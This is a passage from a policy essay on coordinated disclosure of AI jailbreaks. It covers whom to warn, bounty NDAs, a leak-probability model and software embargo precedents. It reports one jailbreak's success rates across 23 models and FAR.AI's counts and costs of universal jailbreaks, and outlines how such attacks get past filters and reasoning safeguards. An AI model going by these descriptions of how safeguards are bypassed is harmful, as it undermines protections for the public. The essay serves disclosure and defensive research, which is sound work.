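A reporting centre could let companies sign up for reports about the models they care about, so that finders and coordinators would not have to work out who is affected. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) describe centres that would tag each report and route it to subscribers. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for example, and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". The paper takes the idea from earlier work by Longpre and others, whose FLARE-AI tool delivers reports in a similar way. When a finder names a model, the tool adds its developer and other relevant bodies to the distribution list.

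Subscription would help most when the model underlying a product isn't publicly known. When Cursor launched Composer 2, for example, outsiders didn't know that it was built from Kimi K2.5. Cursor could have subscribed to reports naming Kimi K2.5 and received them without publicly revealing the connection. API providers and hosting platforms could likewise subscribe to reports about the models they carry.

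The method works less well in the other direction. A finder who broke Composer 2 would have tagged the report "Composer 2", and Moonshot had no obvious reason to follow that tag. Tags also wouldn't reach a developer whose model nobody had tested, unless it subscribed to reports about its competitors' models, and a small company that didn't know the service existed wouldn't be warned at all.

Somebody would also have to decide who may subscribe. If anyone could follow "Llama 3.3", attackers would sign up too and get the jailbreak before most defenders had acted on it. A centre that checked its subscribers would be maintaining a notification list again, but companies could ask to join it, which would be better than waiting for a finder to think of them.

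### Where "everyone affected" ends

The main objection to warning every affected developer is that the list has no clear end. Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own data) and put the result online. If everyone who does this deserves a warning, a jailbreak in one popular model could mean warning thousands of people, many of them anonymous, which would be close to publishing it.

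CERT/CC once identified more than 23,000 Android apps that handled secure connections wrongly, and coordinated with thousands of vendors. This shows that warning a very long list of developers is possible, at least for an organisation with CERT/CC's resources. But CERT/CC also cites a 2016 study by Stock, Pellegrino and Rossow, who found that the main difficulty in warning large numbers of website operators was getting in touch with them. They expected mass warnings to have little effect until somebody solved that problem.

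CERT/CC says participants have to choose how far a warning should go. For a flaw in critical infrastructure, it suggests that it may be best to extend coordination to the organisations that run the equipment. For a mobile app, telling the developer may be enough, because the app then updates itself. A closed model is like the app in this respect, but a fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model doesn't update itself, so the comparison gives no reason to warn only the original developer.

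Another answer is for the finder to warn the developers of the original models, and for each of them to warn the companies that build on its model. This keeps the finder's list short, perhaps eight or nine names in the two cases above. According to FIRST, such handovers can fail because the supplier doesn't know all its downstream users, never set up a trusted channel with them, or leaves them too little time before publication. Moonshot could have passed a warning to Fireworks, and Fireworks to Cursor, but a developer whose model anyone can download from Hugging Face may not know who uses it.

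When a flaw affects many downstream vendors that nobody can identify, CERT/CC relies on publication to help find them, even though it takes them by surprise. If those vendors have many users, CERT/CC considers that a reason to shorten the embargo. On this view, a finder who has made a reasonable effort to reach the developers they can identify has met the obligation to warn everyone, and shouldn't delay publication for the rest.

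When a flaw affects so many vendors that secrecy is difficult, FIRST suggests that the finder or a company publish a limited notice giving the affected products, the worst possible impact and the date of the full announcement, but no hint of how to exploit the flaw. In April 2016 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced five days ahead that they would release fixes for several serious flaws. A similar notice about a jailbreak could name the affected model families, and Cursor could then have prepared without anyone knowing that it used Kimi. But developers would have no patch to install on the day of the full announcement, and attackers would know which models to start probing.

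## Which recipients can be reached, and what each can do

A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Rich Barton-Cooper learned how uncertain both steps are after finding a jailbreak that worked on models from several companies.

### One jailbreak on 23 models

Barton-Cooper came across the jailbreak in September 2025 while generating training data for systems that monitor AI agents. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two or three hours. About three more days of testing showed that it worked, unchanged, on three of the four leading models at the time. It combines techniques others had already published, and Barton-Cooper has published only an outline of it.

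A larger test covered 23 models from seven developers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot, Z.ai and xAI (now SpaceXAI). None came from OpenAI. Barton-Cooper used 179 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Each model received every request twice, once as a plain question and once inside the jailbreak. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing the help was, and only a score of 1 counted as a success.

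Many of the models can reason, meaning they work through a request in writing before answering it. Where possible, Barton-Cooper ran the test once with reasoning set to high and once with it off or as low as the developer allowed. The table gives some results for the second setting.

| Model | Developer | Open-weight | Attack success rate with little or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Yes | 99.4% |
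| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Yes | 99.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Yes | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | No | 34.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Yes | 20.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Yes | 13.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | No | 0% |

Each rate comes from a single run, so a gap of a few points means little. The jailbreak worked most often on open-weight models, but two of them resisted it better than Google's closed model did. Openness is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's developer needs a warning.

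Turning on reasoning lowered the success rate from 99.4% to 23.5% for Kimi K2.5 and from 20.1% to zero for Kimi K3, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still gave full help with 97.2% of the requests. A finder who tested Kimi K3 only with reasoning on would have concluded that Moonshot had nothing to fix.

### What became of the warnings

In September 2025, Barton-Cooper began reporting to developers that had a channel for such reports. xAI's bounty program excluded problems with the company's models but gave an email address for them. Barton-Cooper sent a report to that address in October 2025. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, they received only an automated reply.

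Fear of lawsuits may explain silence like xAI's. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer who records the risks of its models may be giving future plaintiffs evidence of negligence. The motive is plausible, but there is no evidence that xAI had it, and outsiders would see the same silence if too few staff were reading its inbox.

Established organisations have an easier time. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). But developers dispute how serious FAR.AI's findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee they will act.

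Several developers' models have become harder to break with Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, but it isn't clear that any of them improved because of a warning. The strongest case is xAI's Grok 4, which was among the easiest models to break in autumn 2025, yet in later tests the jailbreak worked on only 11.2% of requests. The company had probably added protection after releasing the model, and the report may have prompted it to, but SpaceXAI hasn't confirmed this.

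Grok's later refusals look more like the result of a general effort on biology than the repair of a single jailbreak that worked in every area. In the later tests, Barton-Cooper noticed that a new label for biological risk often appeared in Grok's reasoning just before a refusal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a separate comparison of safeguards, found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but about as many or more on Grok 4.5 in every other area.

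Anthropic's improvement started too early for the warning to have caused it. The jailbreak worked on every request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but on no requests to three newer Claude models. Anthropic had introduced its main classifiers in May 2025, four months before Barton-Cooper found the jailbreak.

Moonshot's improvement came with a new model, Kimi K3, which explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak in at least 86% of its reasoning records. Better general training could explain this. Developers may also have learned from a similar jailbreak that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, developed independently and published.

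To find out whether a warning worked, a finder would have to test the same version of a model before and after the report and ask the developer what it had changed. Comparing an old model with its successor isn't enough.

### Companies that don't accept jailbreak reports

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), the study of 264 AI companies mentioned earlier, shows how common xAI's exclusion is. It drew the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and left out businesses that only put a chatbot on their website. Only 11 of the companies mentioned jailbreaks in their policies. Three accepted jailbreak reports and eight excluded them.

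The 27% acceptance rate that Piao and colleagues give represents three of 11 companies, or about 1% of the whole sample. But most of the other companies in the sample said nothing about jailbreaks, and some of those would probably read a report. A company that excludes jailbreaks from its bounty program may also accept reports of them, because some companies take AI reports through a separate, unpaid channel.

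Google's policy excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. These are better reasons to refuse payment for a report than to ignore it. A jailbreak can harm people outside the session if the model's answer helps the user attack them, and a partial fix can still prevent some of that harm.

Meta excluded some AI flaws because they "cannot consistently be reproduced". That is often true of a strange answer a user gets once, but Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked on 178 of 179 requests to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

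Piao and colleagues tracked the policies only until August 2025. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks. Google pointed people to the reporting tools inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. One is a thumbs-down button with a few labels, and the other is a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither has room to explain how a jailbreak works or comes with a promise that anyone will act.

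An outside finder who contacts only the largest developers still faces this problem, since Google and Meta both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Only 8% of the model developers in the sample had no channel at all, so small size isn't the main obstacle among model developers in general. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

### When one report blocks the next

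OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs accept jailbreaks related to weapons, but a finder must first be admitted and sign the NDA. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without its express consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

These terms are a particular problem for cross-model jailbreaks. Suppose a finder submits one to Anthropic's program and then discovers that it also works on Gemini. On a plain reading, the finder would need Anthropic's consent to warn Google. Anthropic might well give it, but Anthropic would then be deciding whether a competitor learns of a danger to Google's users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous, and an individual finder is unlikely to want to test it in court.

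Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also make exceptions so that finders could tell governments and other affected developers. These exceptions would not give the public any new information.

The current terms may also deter skilled people. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the NDA, and one who was interested in the subject called it a lot to ask. These comments don't show how many people stayed out of the program.

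Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks has very different terms. The company opened it in 2026, after the US government had cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over the model's cyber abilities. It takes reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone may submit a report without an NDA and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The terms explicitly allow finders to report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. But Anthropic pays nothing for reports, and the channel covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

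The difference matters for jailbreaks like Barton-Cooper's, which work for both cyberattacks and weapons. A finder who reported one through the cyber channel could warn Google the same day. But if they also submitted it to the weapons bounty, its NDA might cover the same prompt. The safest course is to get written permission to warn other companies before submitting anything under an NDA.

Anthropic may have a third route. An undated help page, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, offers a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. If the form is still in use, Barton-Cooper and Gleave are too pessimistic when they write that people outside the bounty programs have nowhere to take such a finding.

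Anthropic also has a general security policy, in which the company asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each organisation separately. The policy may not apply to jailbreaks, but it suggests that the company doesn't object in principle to finders warning its competitors.

### Developers of closed models

A closed-model developer has the most options, because every request passes through systems it controls. It can retrain the model, filter requests and answers, monitor the model's reasoning and suspend accounts. It can do some of this quickly, as OpenAI did when it made repairs before launching GPT-5.6.

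A developer can also use a cruder measure while it works on a precise fix. Anthropic deliberately has its cyber classifiers block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and calls this its safety margin. The company can change the size of the margin, and it set a wider one for Fable 5 than for earlier models. After a warning, a developer could widen its margin at once and keep it wide until the fix was ready. This would block more people doing legitimate work, such as programmers looking for flaws in their own code.

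A warning can also help a developer find past misuse. Once it has seen the jailbreak, the developer can search its records to find out whether anyone has already used it. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers after the fact to spot jailbreak attempts, and pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them.

How well a closed developer can use a warning depends on its existing defences, which vary widely. Timm and colleagues, who work with FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, most from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 jailbreaks. An experienced tester put together another 500. The team tried the jailbreaks on the leading models of four developers, using 360 harmful requests spread evenly over five areas: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber.

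Timm and colleagues first tested each jailbreak on eight requests per area, because testing every jailbreak in full would have cost too much. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72. The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by a tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
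|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. FAR.AI's search found nothing on those two models, so the $14,000 given in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower limit.

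The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic scoring against people's judgements of 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The zeros call for more caution because the test left out jailbreaks that adapt to a model's responses, and AISI, which had far more access, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

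Blocking a reported jailbreak doesn't necessarily fix the weakness behind it. On Grok 4.5, for example, Barton-Cooper's jailbreak got a harmful answer to only one of 179 requests, yet hundreds of FAR.AI's combinations worked. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts, so they rewrote the published prompts they drew on, as an attacker could.

A closed-model developer should get several versions of the jailbreak, with an explanation of how it works. FAR.AI gave frontier companies an unredacted version of its report before publication, and sent the affected ones full records of harmful answers. Barton-Cooper's experiments suggest that it also helps to say which parts of the jailbreak matter on which model. Removing one of its six parts cut the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where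 the jailbreak still worked about half the time. A defence aimed at one part might therefore protect one company's users but not another's. Removing another part made no difference on any model tested.

The report should also give the model version, the reasoning setting and the results for each kind of harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning set low, gave full help with 26 of 29 cyber requests, a far higher share than in the other areas, so Google would know where to start. Results for the same requests without the jailbreak are also useful, because a developer can't otherwise tell what the jailbreak adds. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 questions without the jailbreak, mostly on the grounds that the information was already public.

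Developers will want to judge how serious the finding is. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with five levels, from 0 for purely informational findings to 4 for critical ones. The level depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different attack tasks it works on;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
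- how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

The scale doesn't measure how many companies' models the jailbreak works on. A widespread weakness can even score low, because help that attackers can already get elsewhere adds little to what they can do. So a low rating from one developer is no reason to leave the others off the notification list. Under the fourth item, a jailbreak can also become more serious on the day the finder publishes it.

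### API providers that run or resell other companies' models

An API provider that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, as Fireworks does with Kimi K2.5, can filter the model's inputs and outputs, limit what customers may send, and close the accounts of those who misuse it. For people who use the model through that provider, these measures may be the only protection beyond the developer's training of the model, which the provider can't easily change.

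Results from two of Meta's models suggest how much filters might help. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked almost every time on Llama 4 Maverick, which was tested without such filters. Meta's newer Muse Spark 1.1 returned empty replies to 114 of the 179 jailbreak prompts when set to minimal reasoning, and to all 179 with reasoning on. Barton-Cooper took the empty replies as a sign that filters had blocked the requests. The two models also differ in other ways, so filters may not explain the whole difference in results.

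In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) likewise expect a model with added protections to resist jailbreaks better than the same model alone, and better still if the model itself is robust. They haven't yet tested this.

Filters don't help if they recognise only plain requests. When Barton-Cooper asked Grok models the harmful questions directly, the first layer of protection blocked 30% to 41% of them, but it blocked none when the questions used the jailbreak. To train or adjust a filter, an API provider therefore needs examples of the jailbreak, but not the dangerous answers. It also needs harmless requests in a similar style to check for false alarms.

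The provider can also restrict the format of requests. Timm and colleagues point out that attackers can tamper with more than the user's question, including the model's standing instructions and the record of earlier messages. A person using a chatbot usually can't edit these, but a customer with API access often can. If a jailbreak depends on editing them, the finder should say so, because the provider may be able to block such edits for most customers without changing the model.

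A provider that already has a filter could probably update it in days. One without a filter has to choose or build one and test it, which could take most of a typical embargo, and then pay to run it on every request. The best safeguards in FAR.AI's comparison took more than a year of repeated improvement, so a provider starting from scratch can't expect to match them in a few weeks, though it may still be able to block the one jailbreak it has been warned about.

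When a company resells a closed model, the model's developer makes the main repair. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for instance, all offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Resellers need to know which model and version the jailbreak affects, when the developer expects to fix it, and how to check that the fix has reached their customers.

That last check is worth making because different routes to the same model don't always change on the same day. When Fable 5 returned to service on July 1, 2026, Anthropic restored it first on its own products and promised to restore it on the three cloud services "as quickly as possible", though this concerned access to the model rather than a repair. A finder who retests only the developer's own website could declare a jailbreak fixed while it still works elsewhere.

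### Developers of open-weight models

A developer can't repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Maple and colleagues consider it especially risky to publish details of attacks on such models, because no one can patch them centrally. Delaying publication helps only if somebody uses the extra time, for example to add filters to hosted copies.

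Barton-Cooper's results for Kimi K2.5 and K3 show that the next version of a model can resist a jailbreak far better than the last, whatever caused the improvement. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the jailbreak completely and, unlike the larger Claude models, returned no empty replies, which would have pointed to a filter. This suggests that training alone can be enough, but it isn't conclusive, because a filter can also send a short written refusal.

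Retraining a model and testing it again to make such improvements could easily take longer than CERT/CC's default embargo or the notice that Lent and colleagues recommend. A finder can reasonably send the developer material for the next version and publish before that version comes out.

Small open-weight models may need the most work. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful prompts, first unaltered and then with eleven known kinds of jailbreak. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. For the three models with at most 31 billion parameters, the rise was about 21 percentage points. Eight models are too few to prove that size is the reason, and Maple and colleagues call the result tentative. Small models are also the easiest to run on private hardware, where no API provider can add a filter.

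Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with the attack than without it, possibly because they had learned to recognise the typical form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever came with it. This protection is useful, but an attacker may get past it by changing the form. It can also make a model refuse harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

The developer needs to understand the general weakness. Maple and colleagues would tell developers how a safeguard fails but withhold the exact test prompts, partly so that nobody can train a model to pass the benchmark without making it safer. A finder with a single jailbreak can do something similar by sending the developer some versions of it for training and keeping others to test the repair. If the new model refuses only the versions it was trained on, the weakness is still there.

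Many open-weight developers also sell access to their models over the internet. DeepSeek's own chatbot, for example, was on CERT/CC's list in 2025. DeepSeek can add filters to that service and monitor its accounts as quickly as a closed-model developer can. A report to DeepSeek should therefore go both to the people who run the service and to those who train the next model, because the first group can act much sooner.

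### Hosting platforms

A platform that only stores models has little control over how people use them. Hugging Face can put a notice on a model's page, restrict downloads or remove the files, but it can't filter requests to a copy on someone else's computer. A platform that also runs models for customers can do everything an API provider can with the models it runs, and it needs the same information.

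Removing a model's files is rarely a sensible response to a jailbreak. Copies remain elsewhere, and anyone who has one can remove its safeguards without a jailbreak. Removal would also cut off researchers and ordinary users. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked on at least 97% of requests to each of the three DeepSeek models in the test, so a platform that removed every model with a known jailbreak would lose some of its most important ones.

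A platform may be more useful for reaching people the finder can't identify. Uploaders often name the original model on their model's page, so a platform can search for models built on the affected one and contact their owners. It would miss any owner who didn't name the original, as Cursor didn't when it launched Composer 2. To do this, the platform needs the names of the affected models, the planned publication date and a contact for questions. It doesn't need the jailbreak, and neither do the owners until they have shown that they run the model for other people and can add a filter.

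Hugging Face seems open to reports of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues put it among the nine companies that most actively supported such reports, and in its policy the company invited finders to report kinds of threat that the policy didn't list. It may not see a jailbreak in another company's model as its responsibility, though, so a finder should ask before relying on it to pass on a warning.

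## How much secrecy is worth, and how a longer list erodes it

Each company warned about a jailbreak can protect its users, but it could also leak the jailbreak, letting attackers use it while most developers are still preparing fixes. How much danger a longer list adds depends on how careful the recipients are and how long the jailbreak would otherwise have stayed secret.

### The chance that somebody leaks

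Suppose that recipient i has a chance p_i of leaking the jailbreak before the embargo ends, and that a leak by one recipient makes a leak by another neither more nor less likely. Each recipient keeps the secret with probability 1 − p_i, and multiplying these figures together gives the chance that all of them do. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

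If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five recipients and about 45% with thirty. The 2% is an assumption for illustration, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. The table includes a list of nine recipients because the Italian team contacted nine companies about its poems.

| Recipients | If each has a 0.5% chance of leaking | 2% | 5% |
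|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| 9 | 4.4% | 16.6% | 37.0% |
| 30 | 14.0% | 45.5% | 78.5% |

The reliability of recipients can matter more than the length of the list. Thirty very careful recipients are safer than five careless ones, and adding one recipient with a 20% chance of leaking raises the risk about as much as adding eleven with a 2% chance each.

A company's chance of leaking rises with the number of staff who see the report. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking, a company that tells 20 people has about a 2% chance, and one that tells 100 has nearly 10%. So a finder can reduce the risk without dropping any company from the list by asking each one to show the report only to the people who will work on the fix.

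### When one more recipient is worth the risk

A leak by a new recipient does extra harm only if the secret would otherwise have held. Let P be the chance that the jailbreak is already out, or will get out before the embargo ends, without any help from the new recipient. Once the finder adds recipient i, the secret survives only if it would have survived anyway and the new recipient keeps it too. The probability of that is (1 − P) × (1 − p_i), so adding the recipient has raised the chance of the secret getting out by p_i × (1 − P). If an early leak would cause a loss of L, the finder should add the recipient when:

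harm that the recipient's fix prevents > p_i × (1 − P) × L

For example, suppose L, the harm from an early leak, is 100 and each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking. With five companies on the list, and no other way for the secret to get out, warning a sixth adds about 1.8 to the expected harm. The sixth company is worth warning if its fix would prevent more harm than that. A developer with a capable model and many customers should easily meet that standard. A platform that only stores model files probably wouldn't, because it can't filter anyone's requests.

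The expected loss from each further recipient falls as the list grows, since P rises. By the thirtieth, it is about 1.1 units of harm. Suppose that each of thirty companies would prevent 1.3 units. Each one passes the test if the other 29 are already on the list. But together they prevent only 39 units, while the expected loss from a leak is about 45, so it would be better to warn none of them. A finder should therefore compare whole lists as well as single additions, because the more people already know, the easier it is to justify telling another.

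L is hard to estimate. Anthropic's draft severity scale could help a finder rank cyber jailbreaks, but L has to cover the harm on every company's models. L also shrinks during the embargo as companies finish their fixes, so a leak in the last week should do less damage than one in the first.

### Jailbreaks that others will find anyway

The inclusion rule favours a longer list when attackers are likely to find the jailbreak themselves. If there is no chance of that during the embargo, going from five recipients to thirty raises the chance of the secret getting out from about 10% to about 45%. If there is a 50% chance, the same change raises it from about 55% to about 73%, so the extra recipients add about half as much risk.

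Rediscovery also changes how much good a warning does. If an embargo lasts 45 days, a company needs 20 days to fix its model, and nobody else finds the jailbreak, an early warning spares the company's users 20 days of exposure after publication.

Suppose that attackers quietly find the jailbreak on day 10. A warned company is exposed for ten days. An unwarned company doesn't learn of the jailbreak until publication, so it is exposed from day 10 to day 65, which is 45 days longer. But if somebody posts the jailbreak publicly on day 10, the unwarned company can start work at once and is exposed for only ten days longer than the warned one. The risk of quiet rediscovery is therefore a much better reason to warn more developers than the risk of a public leak.

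Barton-Cooper and Pliny independently reached much the same attack. Barton-Cooper had a working version in September 2025. Pliny later published one that worked on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December, so the post came about three months or more after Barton-Cooper's version. An embargo of 45 or even 60 days would have ended by then. But Pliny may have had the jailbreak for some time before posting it, and other people may have found it and kept quiet. Barton-Cooper took the coincidence as a sign that attackers would naturally come across the weakness.

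Some flaws are much easier to find again than others. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source software, wrote to a public security mailing list about a flood of reports from researchers using language models to look for bugs. Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find the same bugs, and to stop handling them under embargo. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that how easily others can find a bug depends on the effort it took to discover, so a bug found by running a small model on a desktop computer is different from one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing.

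Keeping a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 secret achieves little if, as FAR.AI estimated, an attacker can find another for about $58. If the same jailbreak also works on Fable 5, secrecy is worth far more, because the attacker has no cheap substitute. A finder should therefore judge the value of secrecy by the best-defended model the jailbreak works on.

The finder's effort can be a misleading guide to how long rediscovery will take, since somebody else may know a quicker way. OpenAI's automated search of GPT-5.6 was enormous, yet AISI's testers, with their special access, often needed only hours. In the tests Davies described, the time needed to break a new model rose from minutes to hours, which suggests that rediscovery is slowing on the models with the strongest safeguards.

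### When one leak makes another more likely

The leak formula treats recipients as independent, but they often share weak points. In an extreme case, the secret can leak only through the coordinator's mailbox, which someone has a 2% chance of breaking into. The chance of a leak is then 2% whether the list has five names or thirty.

AI tools could be a weak point that many recipients share. Stanley worried that people handling embargoed bugs were putting the details into AI services whose operators train new models on users' prompts. Dahlman thought that training was too slow for this to be the main concern, and that even 90 days was probably too short for the information to reach a new model. The lists they were discussing allow embargoes of at most 14 days.

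Dahlman saw more danger in AI tools that can open files on a user's computer, and quoted Cursor's statement that its agent could read files without asking for confirmation. The general advice was to assume that anyone who receives a secret may leak it.

A longer list of recipients may expose a jailbreak more than an ordinary bug, because a recipient has to enter the jailbreak into a model to test it. A model's developer can do that on its own servers, but a company that builds on somebody else's model may have to send the prompt through one or two other companies, which then have a copy in their records.

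Other connections make the formula understate the risk. A leak is harder to trace when more people have the secret, so each recipient on a long list may take less care. If the chance of a leak rises from 2% to 3% for each of thirty recipients, the chance that at least one leaks rises from about 45% to 60%. One disclosure can also lead to another if a recipient sees part of the secret in public and decides there is no longer any point in keeping the rest.

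### Leaks from software embargoes

Something similar happened with the 2008 DNS attack, which led many makers of DNS software to adopt a defence they had long neglected. Dan Kaminsky, who discovered the attack, met engineers from the main companies that March, and the companies released their fixes together on July 8. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at a conference on August 6 and asked other researchers not to speculate about it in public before then.

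On July 21 Thomas Dullien, a researcher who had not been told the secret, published a guess that was nearly right. Matasano, a security company that knew the details, then posted a full explanation. It quickly took the post down and apologised, but copies had already spread, and attack code was public within days.

The companies preparing the fixes had kept the secret for more than three months. The confirmation came from Matasano, which Kaminsky had briefed after its researchers publicly doubted the finding. Matasano made no DNS software, so it had nothing to fix, and under the inclusion rule there was little reason to give it the details. The leak came 13 days after the patches, which limited the damage to systems whose operators hadn't yet installed them.

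A recipient can also reveal a secret by acting on it. In July 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven, privately told the makers of the operating system OpenBSD about KRACK, an attack on the encryption that protects Wi-Fi networks. OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, objected to holding back a finished fix. Vanhoef agreed to a quiet release, and OpenBSD published the fix on August 30. By then CERT/CC was coordinating the case, and the other companies were waiting for an announcement on October 16.

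OpenBSD had Vanhoef's permission to release its patch early, but this gave anyone who studied the patch 47 days to work out the flaw. Vanhoef later called the decision a mistake and said OpenBSD would in future hear of flaws closer to the end of an embargo. The danger is real, since a few months later outsiders who studied public Linux patches helped force an early announcement of the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws.

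An attacker can learn much less from a new filter on a closed model than from a patch, but might notice that the model has started to refuse a particular style of request. The closest parallel to OpenBSD would be an open-weight developer that releases a new filter, or new examples for safety training, while others are still working on their fixes.

Microsoft has shared flaws with outside companies on a much larger scale. Since 2008 its Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies details of flaws shortly before the fixes come out, so that they can prepare their own products. In March 2012, a few days after Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in its Remote Desktop software, attack code appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised data from the original report in the code. In May Microsoft expelled a member of the program, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies,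 saying it had broken its non-disclosure agreement.

The SharePoint case of 2025 is less clear. Attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into organisations around the world. Microsoft traced the first attempts to July 7, the day before it released its initial fixes, and MAPP members had received details in the preceding two weeks. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the details had leaked from the program. The timing is suspicious, but a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, so people outside the program also knew that a flaw existed.

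In August 2025, according to Bloomberg, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members would instead get a general written description at the same time as the fix. This kept them in the program but limited what they could leak and how early.

These cases show how leaks happen but are little evidence of how often, which MAPP's record can help estimate roughly. By March 2012 it had run about 40 monthly rounds with dozens of members. If each member had a 2% chance of leaking in each round, there should have been dozens of leaks, but Microsoft had confirmed one. That suggests a rate well below 2%, but MAPP members usually have to keep a secret for days, whereas a jailbreak embargo may last for weeks. The count also leaves out unnoticed leaks. If a member had passed details on privately,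 there would have been nothing on a public website for Auriemma to recognise.

There is even less evidence on jailbreaks. The published accounts of Skeleton Key, of CERT/CC's two jailbreaks and of the poems don't mention a leak during the embargo, but three cases are too few to show that leaks are rare. A leaked prompt can also circulate among attackers without anyone connecting it to a private warning, especially if several people could have written something similar.

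### The case for warning no one in advance

If the finder publishes to everyone at once, no company gets a head start on its competitors, and the finder doesn't have to judge which companies to trust. No recipient can leak the jailbreak early, and the finder doesn't have to agree on a date with companies that don't reply. Customers and outside researchers can immediately take precautions or test their own systems. But attackers also learn of the jailbreak before any company has had time to respond.

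Publication may also be safer for the finder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that the legal protection some companies promise to security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. A finder who reports privately to nine companies admits the violation to all nine. Someone who publishes under a pseudonym avoids that admission, though a company may still be able to identify the account from its records.

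Some finders publish because they have given up on private reporting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe researchers who go public to get attention, to retaliate or to force a quick fix. They blame bad reporting channels for this and want better ones. Publicity can push a company to act, but a small company with no filter can't build one quickly.

Dahlman also doubted that dropping embargoes would save work. People have to stop what they are doing to respond to a public announcement, and it doesn't give them more capacity to write fixes. If every report were announced publicly, each would interrupt work on the last. Dahlman would reserve that disruption for real emergencies.

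The case for immediate publication is strongest when attackers already know the method. 0DIN, an AI security firm with its own model-testing tool, checked three of Anthropic's models against catalogues of known attacks. It found 130 jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to the model before finishing. An attacker with the same catalogues would gain little from one more jailbreak for Opus 4.7, but more from a new one for Fable 5.

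### A paper that warned nobody

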